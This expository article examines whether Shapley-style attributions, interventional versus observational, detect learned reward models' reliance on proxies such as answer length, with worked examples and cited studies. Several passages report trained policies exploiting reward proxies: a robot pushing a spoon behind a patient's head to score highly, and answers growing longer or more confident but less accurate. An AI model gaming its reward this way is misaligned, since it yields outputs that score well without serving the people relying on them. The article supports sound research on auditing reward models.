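# Do Shapley-style attributions reveal reliance on proxies in learned reward models?

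## Reward models, proxies and the Shapley value

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a number, meant to reflect human preference, to a response or a state of an environment. Developers use reward models when they cannot write the goal as a rule. People compare examples, the model learns to reproduce their choices, and a second system, the policy, learns to produce whatever scores well. A reward model can go wrong by scoring a feature, such as answer length, that merely accompanied the quality people wanted. A popular way to look for this error is to divide each score among the parts of the input. The best-known rule for doing so is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game.

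### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual training data are pairs: a person sees a prompt and two responses, and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests from 1952, gives each item a hidden strength p and sets its chance of winning to its share of the two strengths combined. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

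$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_j-r_i}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher item a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard construction. Engineers take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into a single number r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. They then adjust the parameters to make the following loss small over all pairs, where c marks the chosen response and j the rejected one:

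$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_j)\big).$$

In robotics and games, the same formula applies to whole trajectories, with the sum of the rewards along a trajectory in place of a single score.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes no predicted choice, even if the constant differs between prompts, so a raw score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

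Even infinitely many comparisons of trajectories would not determine the reward function uniquely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the reward can still vary in two ways. It can be adjusted so that every trajectory's total shifts by the same amount. It can also take any value on steps that the environment can never reach, which leaves more room for variation. This second kind of variation matters for attribution because several methods score inputs unlike anything in the training data.

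Once the reward model exists, developers train the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from where it started. They maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved. The best policy under this objective, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set out, gives each response a probability proportional to

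$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where π_ref is the starting policy. A constant per prompt drops out of this expression as well. The scale of the reward does not: doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

### Proxies and reliance

The intended quality is what the people who gave the preferences wanted to reward, such as correctness or safe driving. A proxy is a feature that accompanies the intended quality in the training data but that nobody meant to reward. A reward model relies on a proxy if changing the proxy while holding everything else fixed changes the reward.

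Length is the most familiar proxy for language models, but people have suspected others. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes exclamation marks and bold type among its biases. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies against rewards learned from three sets of preferences, then compared outputs of similar length before and after training. On WebGPT, a set of long-form answers to questions, training raised the average reward by 0.82, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so nearly all of the gain came from writing more. When they rewarded length alone, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of simulated comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward.

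This is strong evidence that length drove the training, but weaker evidence of reliance in the sense just defined. Longer answers usually contain more, and Singhal and colleagues grant that optimising for length may be legitimate. It is also hard to change only the length of an answer, since adding words adds content.

The other standard example, which is cleaner, comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A network learns to drive by copying a human. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on, which is useless on the road. This example involves a policy and no reward model. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) extends it to reward learning, where a system that observes human drivers may learn to give positive reward to braking when the light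 is on, although the light is not why anyone brakes.

A toy version shows why the training data cannot prevent this. Let b be 1 when the car brakes and l be 1 when the light is on. In the recorded drives b and l are always equal, so the rewards r = b and r = l are equal at every recorded moment and predict the same choice for every pair of drives. More comparisons of this kind cannot favour one reward over the other. An intervention, such as switching on the light in a car that is not braking, would separate them.

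### What "relies on the proxy" can mean

People who ask whether a reward model relies on a proxy may mean any of three things, and the answers differ between the two toy rewards.

As defined above, a reward model relies on a proxy if changing only the proxy changes the score. If we flip the light and leave the brakes as they are, the score changes under r = l but not under r = b. Reliance in this sense is a property of the function and doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed.

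Information about the proxy reaches the score through other inputs even when r = b. An observer who knows only that the light is on can predict the score perfectly, because she can infer the state of the brakes from the light. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with real data, a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Changing someone's recorded body mass index cannot change the prediction, but waist circumference carries much of the same information. This may matter to someone who worries that information about a banned sensitive attribute still reaches a model through other inputs.

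Whether a policy trained on the reward will exploit the proxy depends as much on the policy's available actions as on the reward. If the only way to light the lamp is to brake, then r = l and r = b give the same reward for every available action. If the policy also has a separate switch for the lamp, it can light the lamp without braking, which r = l rewards and r = b does not.

A policy can severely exploit a reward model that does well in ordinary testing. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) describes a reward model trained for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the example trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between their positions tracked the distance between them, and the model learned to use the signed difference. It classified 97.6%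 of unseen pairs correctly. But a policy that optimised the learned reward pushed the spoon towards the head and even behind it, where the signed difference keeps falling. That policy succeeded 60% of the time, against 99% for a policy trained on the true reward, yet it scored more than twice as high on the learned reward (277 against 124).

Removing one proxy from the reward does not necessarily end exploitation either. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the score of a current open reward model, the policy's answers became shorter, but they also became more confident in wording and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that a common measure of reliance, the coefficients of the best linear fit of the reward to a set of features, depends on which responses are used in the fit. A reward model can therefore pass an audit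 on one set of responses and fail on those that a trained policy later writes.

A proxy can also have a large effect on the score without affecting behaviour, or a small effect on the score that matters a lot to behaviour. Michaud and colleagues observe that multiplying every reward by a positive constant changes the outputs a great deal but leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the outputs and still change the policy. (With the Kullback–Leibler penalty in place, the scale does matter, as above.) People who run an attribution method on a reward model usually want to know about exploitation and hope that reliance is a fair guide to it, but depending on the method, the result may measure information instead.

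### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v, which gives every group of players, or coalition, a number. In attribution the players are the units that receive credit: input variables, words, sentences or attributes of a response. Let the players join one at a time in some order, and credit each with the amount by which its arrival raises the value. A player's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders. Grouping together the orders in which the same coalition S has arrived before player i gives the usual formula:

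$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S precede i when the order is random.

Suppose a reward model gives a short wrong answer to some prompt a score of 0, a short correct answer 2, a long wrong answer 1, and a long correct answer 5. We treat correctness and length as the two players in a game and want to divide the 5 between them.

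| Order of joining | Credit to correctness | Credit to length |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, then length | 2 − 0 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Length, then correctness | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 2 |

Length receives a Shapley value of 2, which is the average of the 1 point that lengthening adds to a wrong answer and the 3 points it adds to a correct one. No single edit changes the score by 2, because the Shapley value averages over several situations, including ones that differ from the answer being explained.

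Adding 100 to all four scores would not change the table's results, since every entry is a difference. For the same reason, the arbitrary constant that preference data leave in each prompt's scores does not affect Shapley values as long as the prompt stays the same. If the words of the prompt are players, removing them changes the prompt, and the arbitrary constants then affect the attributions.

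The case for this rule over others rests on four axioms.

- Efficiency: the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), the full value minus the value with no players. In the example, 3 + 2 = 5.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same credit.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.

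Because Shapley values are linear, the attributions for a weighted ensemble of models are the same weighted combination of the attributions for each model (*Asymmetric Shapley values*, 2019). The attributions for an average of five reward models, or for a reward minus a length penalty, can therefore be computed from those of the components, provided the games are built in the same way.

Shapley proved that his value is the only one to satisfy all four axioms, and the example shows why. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the general version of the argument. Any game is a weighted sum of "unanimity games", each of which is worth 1 if every member of a particular group is present and 0 otherwise. The game above is 2 times the unanimity game for correctness alone, plus 1 times the one for length alone, plus 2 times the one for both together. In each of these,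 the null-player axiom gives nothing to players outside the group, while symmetry and efficiency split the value equally among its members. By linearity, correctness gets 2 + 1 = 3 and length gets 1 + 1 = 2. The judgement lies in splitting equally the 2 units that appear only when an answer is both correct and long, since those units belong to neither feature alone.

### Methods in the Shapley family

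The exact formula requires the value of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n players. That is about a million for 20 players, and far too many to evaluate when the players are the words of an ordinary paragraph. Much of the literature is about avoiding this computation. The simplest method is to sample orderings of the players at random and average the credit each player receives, which gives an unbiased estimate that improves with the number of samples.

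KernelSHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), scores a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values in polynomial time, so it can't be applied directly to a reward model built on a neural network. Owen values apply to players that come in groups, such as words within sentences, and average only over orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively.

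Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, is for models with continuous inputs and usable derivatives. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′, the reference input, to the actual input x, and adds up the sensitivity of the output f to each feature along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

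The attributions again sum to f(x) − f(x′). The formula is an instance of the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends Shapley's idea to games in which, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) puts it, each individual player makes a negligible contribution. The formula gives the ordinary Shapley value for a linear model with a zero baseline, but not in general. For example, suppose f = x₁x₂², evaluated at the point (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The ordinary Shapley value gives each feature ½, because f is zero if either feature is zero, while integrated gradients gives ⅓ to the first and ⅔ to the second.

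All of these explain one score at a time. To find which features matter to the model overall, practitioners average the absolute values of the attributions over many examples and rank the features by the result. Chen and colleagues rank genes this way in a study of simulated drug response. Without absolute values, positive and negative attributions would cancel, so if length added 1 to half the scores and subtracted 1 from the other half, its average would be zero. But the ranking then omits the direction of an effect, and it can understate a rare one. A proxy worth 5 points on one response in a hundred averages 0.05 and ranks below a feature worth 0.1 on every response, although a policy trained to maximize reward could learn to produce the rare case every time.

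### From a model to a game

The game of correctness and length started with four given values of v, but for a real reward model we have to compute them. The model scores only complete responses, so it cannot score one that is correct but has no particular length. To compute v(S) for a coalition S, we therefore have to choose what replaces the features outside S. The replacement could be a fixed baseline, values drawn from the data regardless of the features in S (the interventional value function), or values drawn from the data given the features in S (the observational value function).

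Chen and colleagues call this step "non-trivial". Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue more bluntly in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the versions in use give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". They attribute this to the axioms applying to the game v rather than the model f. For instance, the null-player axiom guarantees zero credit to a player that adds nothing in the game, but whether an input that f never uses is such a player depends on how one builds the game.

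Even the choice of a fixed baseline can determine which feature gets the credit. Sarpong and Commey use the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). If x₁ means "correct" and x₂ means "long", the model rewards only answers that are both. Each feature gets ½ when the baseline is a short wrong answer, (0, 0), but length gets all the credit when the baseline is a short correct answer, (1, 0). The model and the response are the same in both cases, and both divisions satisfy all four axioms, which specify how to divide the value of a game but not how to turn a model into a game.

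## Interventional and observational value functions

Let X be an input drawn at random from the data, and let x be the particular input whose score we want to explain. For a coalition S, write x_S for the values of the features in S and X_S̄ for the features outside it. The interventional value function keeps x_S and fills in the rest with values drawn from the data regardless of x_S:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big].$$

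The *do* operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, marks values that someone has set rather than merely observed. To estimate v(S), one replaces the features outside S with those of a randomly chosen example, scores the resulting input, and averages the scores over many such examples.

The observational value function uses ordinary conditioning:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

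The observational value function is the average score of inputs that share the values x_S. If S contains only length, the interventional function combines the answer's length with the other features of answers of all lengths, and averages the resulting scores. The observational function averages over actual answers of that length, which may be better than most. Many papers call the interventional version marginal and the observational version conditional.

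With a single baseline x′, the value function is v(S) = f(x_S, x′_S̄), which is the interventional value function when x′ is the only reference input. Because Shapley values are linear in the value function, interventional attributions are the average of single-baseline attributions over baselines drawn from the data.

Both value functions give the average score when no features are known and f(x) when all features are known. Their attributions therefore have the same sum and differ only in how they divide it among the features.

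### A reward with two features

Suppose a reward model computes r = a·q + b·l, where q is the quality of an answer and l is its length. The two variables are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The model relies on length exactly when b is not zero. The expected length of an answer of quality q is ρq, and the expected quality of an answer of length l is ρl. Together with the zero means, these expectations are enough to compute both the interventional and observational value functions.

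| Known features | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Quality | aq | aq + bρq |
| Length | bl | bl + aρl |
| Both | aq + bl | aq + bl |

Length can join first or second, and its credit is the average of the two contributions. In the interventional game it adds bl either way, so

$$\phi_l = bl.$$

In the observational game it adds bl + aρl when it joins first and bl − bρq when it joins second, so

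$$\phi_l = bl + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,(al - bq).$$

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the rule behind the observational column, which applies to any linear model and replaces each unknown feature with its expected value given the known ones. The two formulas are identical when ρ = 0, and Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the same holds for any function when the features are independent.

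Now take an answer one standard deviation above average in both quality and length, with ρ = 0.8.

| Reward model | Interventional credit to length | Observational credit to length |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only quality (a = 1, b = 0) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Uses only length (a = 0, b = 1) | 1 | 0.6 |

An auditor who used observational attributions and took any nonzero credit as evidence of reliance would raise a false alarm about the first model. A higher threshold would not help much. For any reward with a + b = 1, the observational credit to length at this answer is 0.4 + 0.2b, so it only rises from 0.4 with no reliance to 0.6 with complete reliance. Averaging absolute values over many answers doesn't remove the false alarm either, because the quality-only model still gets an average of about 0.32 for length and 0.58 for quality.

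The observational version can also miss reliance entirely. For example, the model that uses only length gives a score of 0.4 to an answer with q = 1 and l = 0.4. This answer is a bit short for its quality but ordinary at this correlation. The observational credit to length is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and quality receives the entire 0.4, so the model appears to reward only quality.

Interventional credit can also miss reliance on length, since b·l is zero for an answer of average length however large b is. Averaging absolute values over many answers fixes this for a linear model, because the average of |b·l| is zero only if b is zero. This is not guaranteed in general for nonlinear models.

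### Null players and dummy features

Giving length a credit of 0.4 is consistent with Shapley's axioms, even though the model never uses length. The null-player axiom concerns the game v, and length is not a null player in the observational game. Adding length first raises the value from 0 to 0.8, because a long answer is probably good. Adding it after quality changes nothing, so its average contribution is 0.4.

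Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state a separate requirement, the dummy axiom, about the function f. A feature is a dummy if changing its value never changes the output of f, whatever values the other features have. A dummy must get zero credit. Length is a dummy whenever b = 0.

Under the interventional value function, every dummy (a feature that f ignores) is a null player, because overwriting it leaves every score in the average unchanged. Under the observational function, learning a dummy's value can still change the distribution of the features that f depends on. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the same point with f = x₁ and a second feature that always equals the first. They write that the Shapley value respects the null-player axiom for the game, "but we certainly care about 'sensitivity for f'".

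This happens with real data too. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a sparse linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. Observational attributions also gave nonzero credit to the other seven, while single-baseline attributions gave them zero.

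The same experiment exposed a practical problem with the observational version. Few patients share an exact value of a continuous measurement, and if nobody shares any of a patient's values, knowing a single feature leaves only that patient in the matching set. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same amount. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to make the attributions equal in this way. Counting nearby values as matches avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide.

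### The case for each side

The disagreement began with *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the 2017 paper behind the SHAP software. The paper defined v(S) observationally, but conditional distributions are hard to estimate, so its KernelSHAP method assumed that the features were independent and computed the interventional version instead. Aas and colleagues tried to correct this approximation. Janzing and colleagues replied that the approximation had been the right quantity all along and that the corrections made it worse.

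Janzing and colleagues distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers given to a program as inputs. Long answers may be good for many reasons in the world, but those reasons are not available to the program, and setting one of its inputs leaves the others unchanged. The effect of fixing x_S is therefore an average over the marginal distribution of the other inputs, and computing it requires no knowledge of causal relationships outside the program. This matches the definition of reliance for reward models, in which one changes the proxy and holds everything else fixed.

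Aas and colleagues hold that v(S) should represent the prediction when only the features in S are known. The conditional expectation is the guess of that prediction that minimizes squared error. If we know that an answer is long, our guess should take into account what long answers are usually like. On this view, the interventional version is an estimate that falsely assumes the features are independent.

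Both groups ran experiments on linear models with Gaussian features, and each found its own version more accurate. Aas and colleagues explained 1,000 predictions of a three-feature model and found that KernelSHAP did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with three features and more with ten, and found smaller errors for the interventional version. The two groups measured error against different targets, so their results don't conflict. Aas and colleagues used the exact observational Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues used each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. The experiments show how well each method estimates the target its group chose, so they can't be used to choose between the targets.

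Aas and colleagues concede a point to defenders of interventional value functions, perhaps unintentionally. In explaining why the axioms suit predictions, they write that nonzero credit for a feature with "no influence on the prediction would be very odd". If influence means an effect on the output of f, their own value function gives an unused feature nonzero credit whenever it is correlated with a used one.

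Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend the observational choice on different grounds in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They see little reason for an explanation to depend on which formula training found when many formulas can give the same outputs on every input that occurs in the data. Observational attributions are identical for any two models that agree on those inputs, whereas interventional attributions can differ because they also depend on outputs for hybrid inputs that never occur, where training did not constrain the models.

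They also show that when a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, the observational v(S) is the probability of the label given the features in S, so the attributions measure how informative each feature is about the label. To check this, they trained a model to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten. Each drug's observational credit, averaged over the data, agreed with the average gain in accuracy from adding that drug.

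This is only partly useful to someone auditing a reward model. If the model predicts human choices well, observational credit to length will mostly reflect how well length predicts those choices, which is a fact about the annotators and the answers they saw. A policy trained against the reward will also produce responses absent from the preference data. Two rewards that agree on the data, such as one for braking and one for the brake light, may then lead to different behaviour, but observational attributions cannot distinguish them.

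### Excluded attributes and indirect influence

The observational value function has an advantage when the concern is what information the inputs carry. In redlining, American lenders refused loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, and the neighbourhood stood in for race. If a model takes neighbourhood but not race as an input, race correctly gets zero interventional credit, because the model has no race input to change. But neighbourhood can still carry information about race, and observational credit can reflect that correlation.

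*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler and Falk, 2016) studies how a feature can affect outcomes through other, related features. Its audit requires neither retraining nor knowledge of how the model works. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) connects this line of work to the choice of value function. Some people find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no interventional effect, while others see such credit as a way to notice that a model is using an undesirable proxy. Observational attributions suit the second group because they can credit an unused feature that helps predict the features the model does use.

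Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional credit for sex fell to zero, while its observational credit stayed about the same. I think both results are right, because the fine-tuned network barely responds to the input for sex, yet its predictions for men and women are much the same as before.

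Chen and colleagues found the same effect in their mortality model, where nobody had tried to hide a feature. They fitted the model to data from 25,535 people in an American health survey. The model does not use body mass index, and interventional attributions gave it no credit. When they added it as a fifth player in the observational game, it received credit, and the four features the model does use received relatively less. They suggest using this effect to find sensitive attributes that a model depends on implicitly, but note that plain correlation analysis can also find proxies.

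The mortality study also shows that observational credit depends on which features the analyst lists. In the two-feature reward, suppose the model uses only quality and the answer has q = l = 1. If quality is the only feature listed, it gets the full credit of 1. Listing length as well reduces that to 0.6, though the model and the answer are unchanged. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example in which one feature duplicates another, and conclude that two fairness audits of the same function could give different numbers depending on whether the auditor includes both features.

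When b = 0, the reward model does not use length, but the formula still gives length an observational credit of ½ρal, half the product of the correlation, the weight on quality and the length of the answer. This credit is the same whether the developers chose to reward quality for its own sake or as a disguise for length. That may not matter in lending, since people can object to a racial disparity whatever the intention behind it. It matters a great deal for reward models, because if good answers in the data tend to be longer, length will get observational credit even under a perfect reward model, and nobody should want to train that credit away.

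An audit can also look for indirect influence without observational attributions. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a classifier trained to predict a protected attribute from the Shapley values of a model's decisions. If it does better than chance, the model is treating the groups differently, even if the effects cancel and both groups have the same approval rate. But the same approach would flag the quality-only reward, because its interventional credit to quality is q, which predicts length well when ρ = 0.8. This would happen with either value function, since the test checks whether the attributions carry information about length.

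### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational attributions depends on their purpose. They recommend interventional attributions, which are "true to the model", for understanding how a particular model behaves. Observational attributions may be preferable for learning about the process that generated the data, as in the search for genes that drive a drug response.

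Their example of the first purpose is a bank. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational Shapley values. Then they set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time in ranked order, and recorded the model's predicted log odds of default. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

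This result was close to guaranteed. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so the interventional credit for a feature is exactly the amount by which the log odds change when someone sets it to its average. The ranking therefore lists the largest available changes. The experiment does show how an applicant who followed the observational ranking instead might spend effort on a feature that the model ignores. The experiment also assumes that she can change one feature without changing the others, which is possible for a program's inputs but often not for a person's actual circumstances.

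Kumar and colleagues are less willing to choose between the two value functions based on the purpose of the attribution. They call the choice a "catch-22" because the observational version requires modeling how all the features relate, while the interventional version requires scoring inputs unlike any in the data.

The choice of value function for auditing a reward model depends mainly on how reliance is defined. An auditor who wants to know whether the score changes when only the length changes needs the interventional version or a direct test. Observational attributions could help show whether high-scoring answers in a dataset tend to be long, but a scatter plot of score against length would do nearly as well.

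### Other value functions and recent work

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020), one of two proposals beyond the interventional and observational value functions, applies the *do* operator to the features as they exist in the world, so that intervening on one feature also changes whatever it causes. Suppose extra length makes answers better because writers use the space to add substance. Lengthening an answer then raises its expected quality, so length gets credit even if the reward depends only on quality. If instead good writers have more to say, then quality causes length, and lengthening an answer doesn't improve it, so length gets no credit. The same model and data therefore give different attributions under the two causal assumptions, and the correlation between length and quality isn't enough to determine which assumption is true.

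Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object both to scoring implausible hybrids and to crediting unused features. Their value function sets the known features as the interventional one does, but averages only over inputs within a chosen region Z of plausible data:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z\big].$$

The restriction reintroduces some of the correlation between features. In the two-feature example, let Z be the ellipse that contains the most typical 95% of answers. When we fix the length at 1, the ellipse excludes most low-quality answers, so the average quality of the remaining answers is about 0.44 rather than 0. Length then gets an attribution of about 0.22 under the quality-only reward, roughly midway between the interventional 0 and the observational 0.4. The table compares these choices at q = l = 1 and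 ρ = 0.8.

| Value function | Credit to length, quality-only reward | Credit to length, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 |
| Observational | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Causal, if length raises quality | 0.4 | 1 |
| Causal, if quality raises length | 0 | 0.6 |
| Restricted to the 95% ellipse | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Work from the past two years has not settled the dispute, and much of it starts from one side. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the observational version as now standard and sets the interventional one aside. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also adopts the observational version, arguing that the alternatives put too much weight on a model's algebraic structure. That is a fair complaint from someone studying the data, but an auditor looking for reliance is trying to find that algebraic structure. An earlier survey of estimation methods,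 *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), reports an argument that only the observational version is consistent with the axioms of probability. The argument is persuasive if v(S) is meant to describe what someone should expect on learning x_S, but much less so if it is meant to describe what happens when someone sets x_S.

Other researchers don't prescribe either kind of value function. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, mainly use observational value functions to explain agents' behaviour, but their framework accepts either kind, and they describe the objection about unused features. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and ask researchers to report which value function they used.

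That request matters in practice because popular software packages estimate different value functions. KernelSHAP estimates the interventional version. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, estimates the observational one, and its developers warn that the interventional version misleads when features are highly dependent. If two auditors examined the quality-only reward at q = l = 1, the one using KernelSHAP would report a Shapley value of 0 for length, and the one using *shapr* would report about 0.4.

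## What correlated inputs do to the attributions

In the two-feature reward r = a·q + b·l, the observational credit to length is bl + ½ρ(al − bq). Now let the correlation ρ between quality and length rise to 1, so that l = q for every answer in the data. The credit becomes

$$\phi_l=\phi_q=\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)\,l.$$

Quality q and length l are equal for every answer in the data, so the scores and observational attributions there depend only on the sum of a reward's two weights. The rewards r = q, r = l and r = 5q − 4l therefore give every answer the same score, even though the third penalises length heavily, and observational attributions split that score equally between quality and length. For an answer one standard deviation above average, length gets an observational credit of +½ under all three rewards, but its interventional credits are 0, 1 and −4 respectively.

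The problem grows gradually as the correlation ρ approaches 1. For rewards with a + b = 1 and an answer with q = l = 1, the observational credit to length is ½ρ + (1 − ρ)b. The model's reliance on length, b, affects only the second term, which shrinks as ρ grows. At ρ = 0.99, the credit is 0.495 for a reward that ignores length (b = 0) and 0.505 for one that uses only length (b = 1).

### Rewards that agree on the data

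The result also holds for nonlinear rewards. The observational v(S) averages only over the support, the set of inputs that can occur. For a fixed data distribution, two reward models that give the same score to every input in the support therefore have the same v(S) for every coalition and the same Shapley values. The converse holds up to a constant. Attributions sum to f(x) minus the average score, so two models with identical attributions at every input can differ on the support only by a constant, which has no meaning in a reward.

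This argument covers only inputs with zero probability. Taufiq and colleagues prove that if two models differ on a region with positive probability, however small, their observational attributions can differ without limit. This is because a few huge scores can dominate an average. For example, adding 1,000 points to one answer in a thousand raises a reward model's average score by 1. But if a sample of preference data contains no such answers, an estimate from it cannot reflect them.

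Perfectly correlated features can also change the credit given to other features. In the example from Kumar and colleagues, when an analyst lists both B and its copy, another feature A joins before both of them in only a third of the orders, whereas it joined before B alone in half. In the earlier game, correctness adds 2 points to a short answer and 4 to a long one. If we treat the game's values as observational and list length twice, as a word count and a character count, the credit to correctness rises from 3 to 3.33. The two copies of length get 0.83 each, or 1.67 together, compared with 2 when length is listed once. With ten copies, each would get about 0.12. An auditor who lists every available measure of length could therefore find all of them near the bottom of the ranking.

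Credit can also spread when the dependence runs only one way. *RelShap* (2026) considers a linear model f = αx₁ + βx₂ in which x₁ determines x₂ but not the reverse. If the value function fills in x₂ whenever x₁ is known, half of x₂'s interventional credit moves to x₁. For instance, an answer's word count determines whether it passes 300 words. If a reward model used only the 300-word mark, the exact word count would still get half the credit.

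### What the policy can reach

A reward model's scores outside the support of the preference data matter because the policy's answers move away from those in the data. For many predictive models, only scores on the support matter, because future inputs will resemble past ones.

How much this matters depends on which answers the policy can write. Suppose quality and length in the starting policy's answers are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation c, which may differ from the correlation ρ in the preference data. The best policy under the Kullback–Leibler penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. For our linear reward, this raises average quality by (a + cb)/β and average length by (b + ca)/β. The table gives these changes for β = 1.

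| Reward | Changes if c = 0.99 | Changes if c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| q | +1.00, +0.99 | +1.00, +0.30 |
| l | +0.99, +1.00 | +0.30, +1.00 |
| 5q − 4l | +1.04, +0.95 | +3.80, −2.50 |

If good answers are almost always long in the starting policy's output too, the three rewards produce nearly the same policy, so it does little harm that observational attributions can hardly distinguish the rewards. If the starting policy often writes long poor answers and short good ones, the three rewards produce different policies. The preference data can't show which case applies, because c is a property of the policy.

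An auditor could compute observational attributions on the policy's own answers. Beechey and colleagues do something similar when they explain an agent's behaviour by conditioning on the distribution of states the agent visits. If the two features have a correlation of 0.3 and an answer is one standard deviation above the policy's average in both, length gets a credit of 0.15 under the quality-only reward and 0.85 under the length-only one, a much clearer difference. However, the auditor can compute these attributions only after the policy is trained, and they change with every new policy even if the reward model stays the same.

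### Scores for answers that never occur

Interventional attributions can separate the three rewards because they use scores for answers unlike those in the data. Pairing a length one standard deviation above average with the quality of randomly chosen answers creates hybrids. At ρ = 0.8, 31% of them fall outside the ellipse that contains the most typical 95% of real answers, and at ρ = 0.99, 85% do. Interventional attributions therefore depend most on atypical hybrids when the correlation is high, which is also when observational attributions are least able to detect reliance.

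Some hybrids are impossible as well as unusual. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with a third feature that is the product of the first two, so that changing any one of them alone breaks the relation. Text has constraints of this kind. An answer's word count equals its number of sentences times their average length, and nobody can write an answer that violates this. A reward model that reads text also needs an actual text to score. To separate length from content, someone has to write a long reply with the content of a short one, and the score will depend on how they pad it. (Masking words to "remove" them creates similar problems.)

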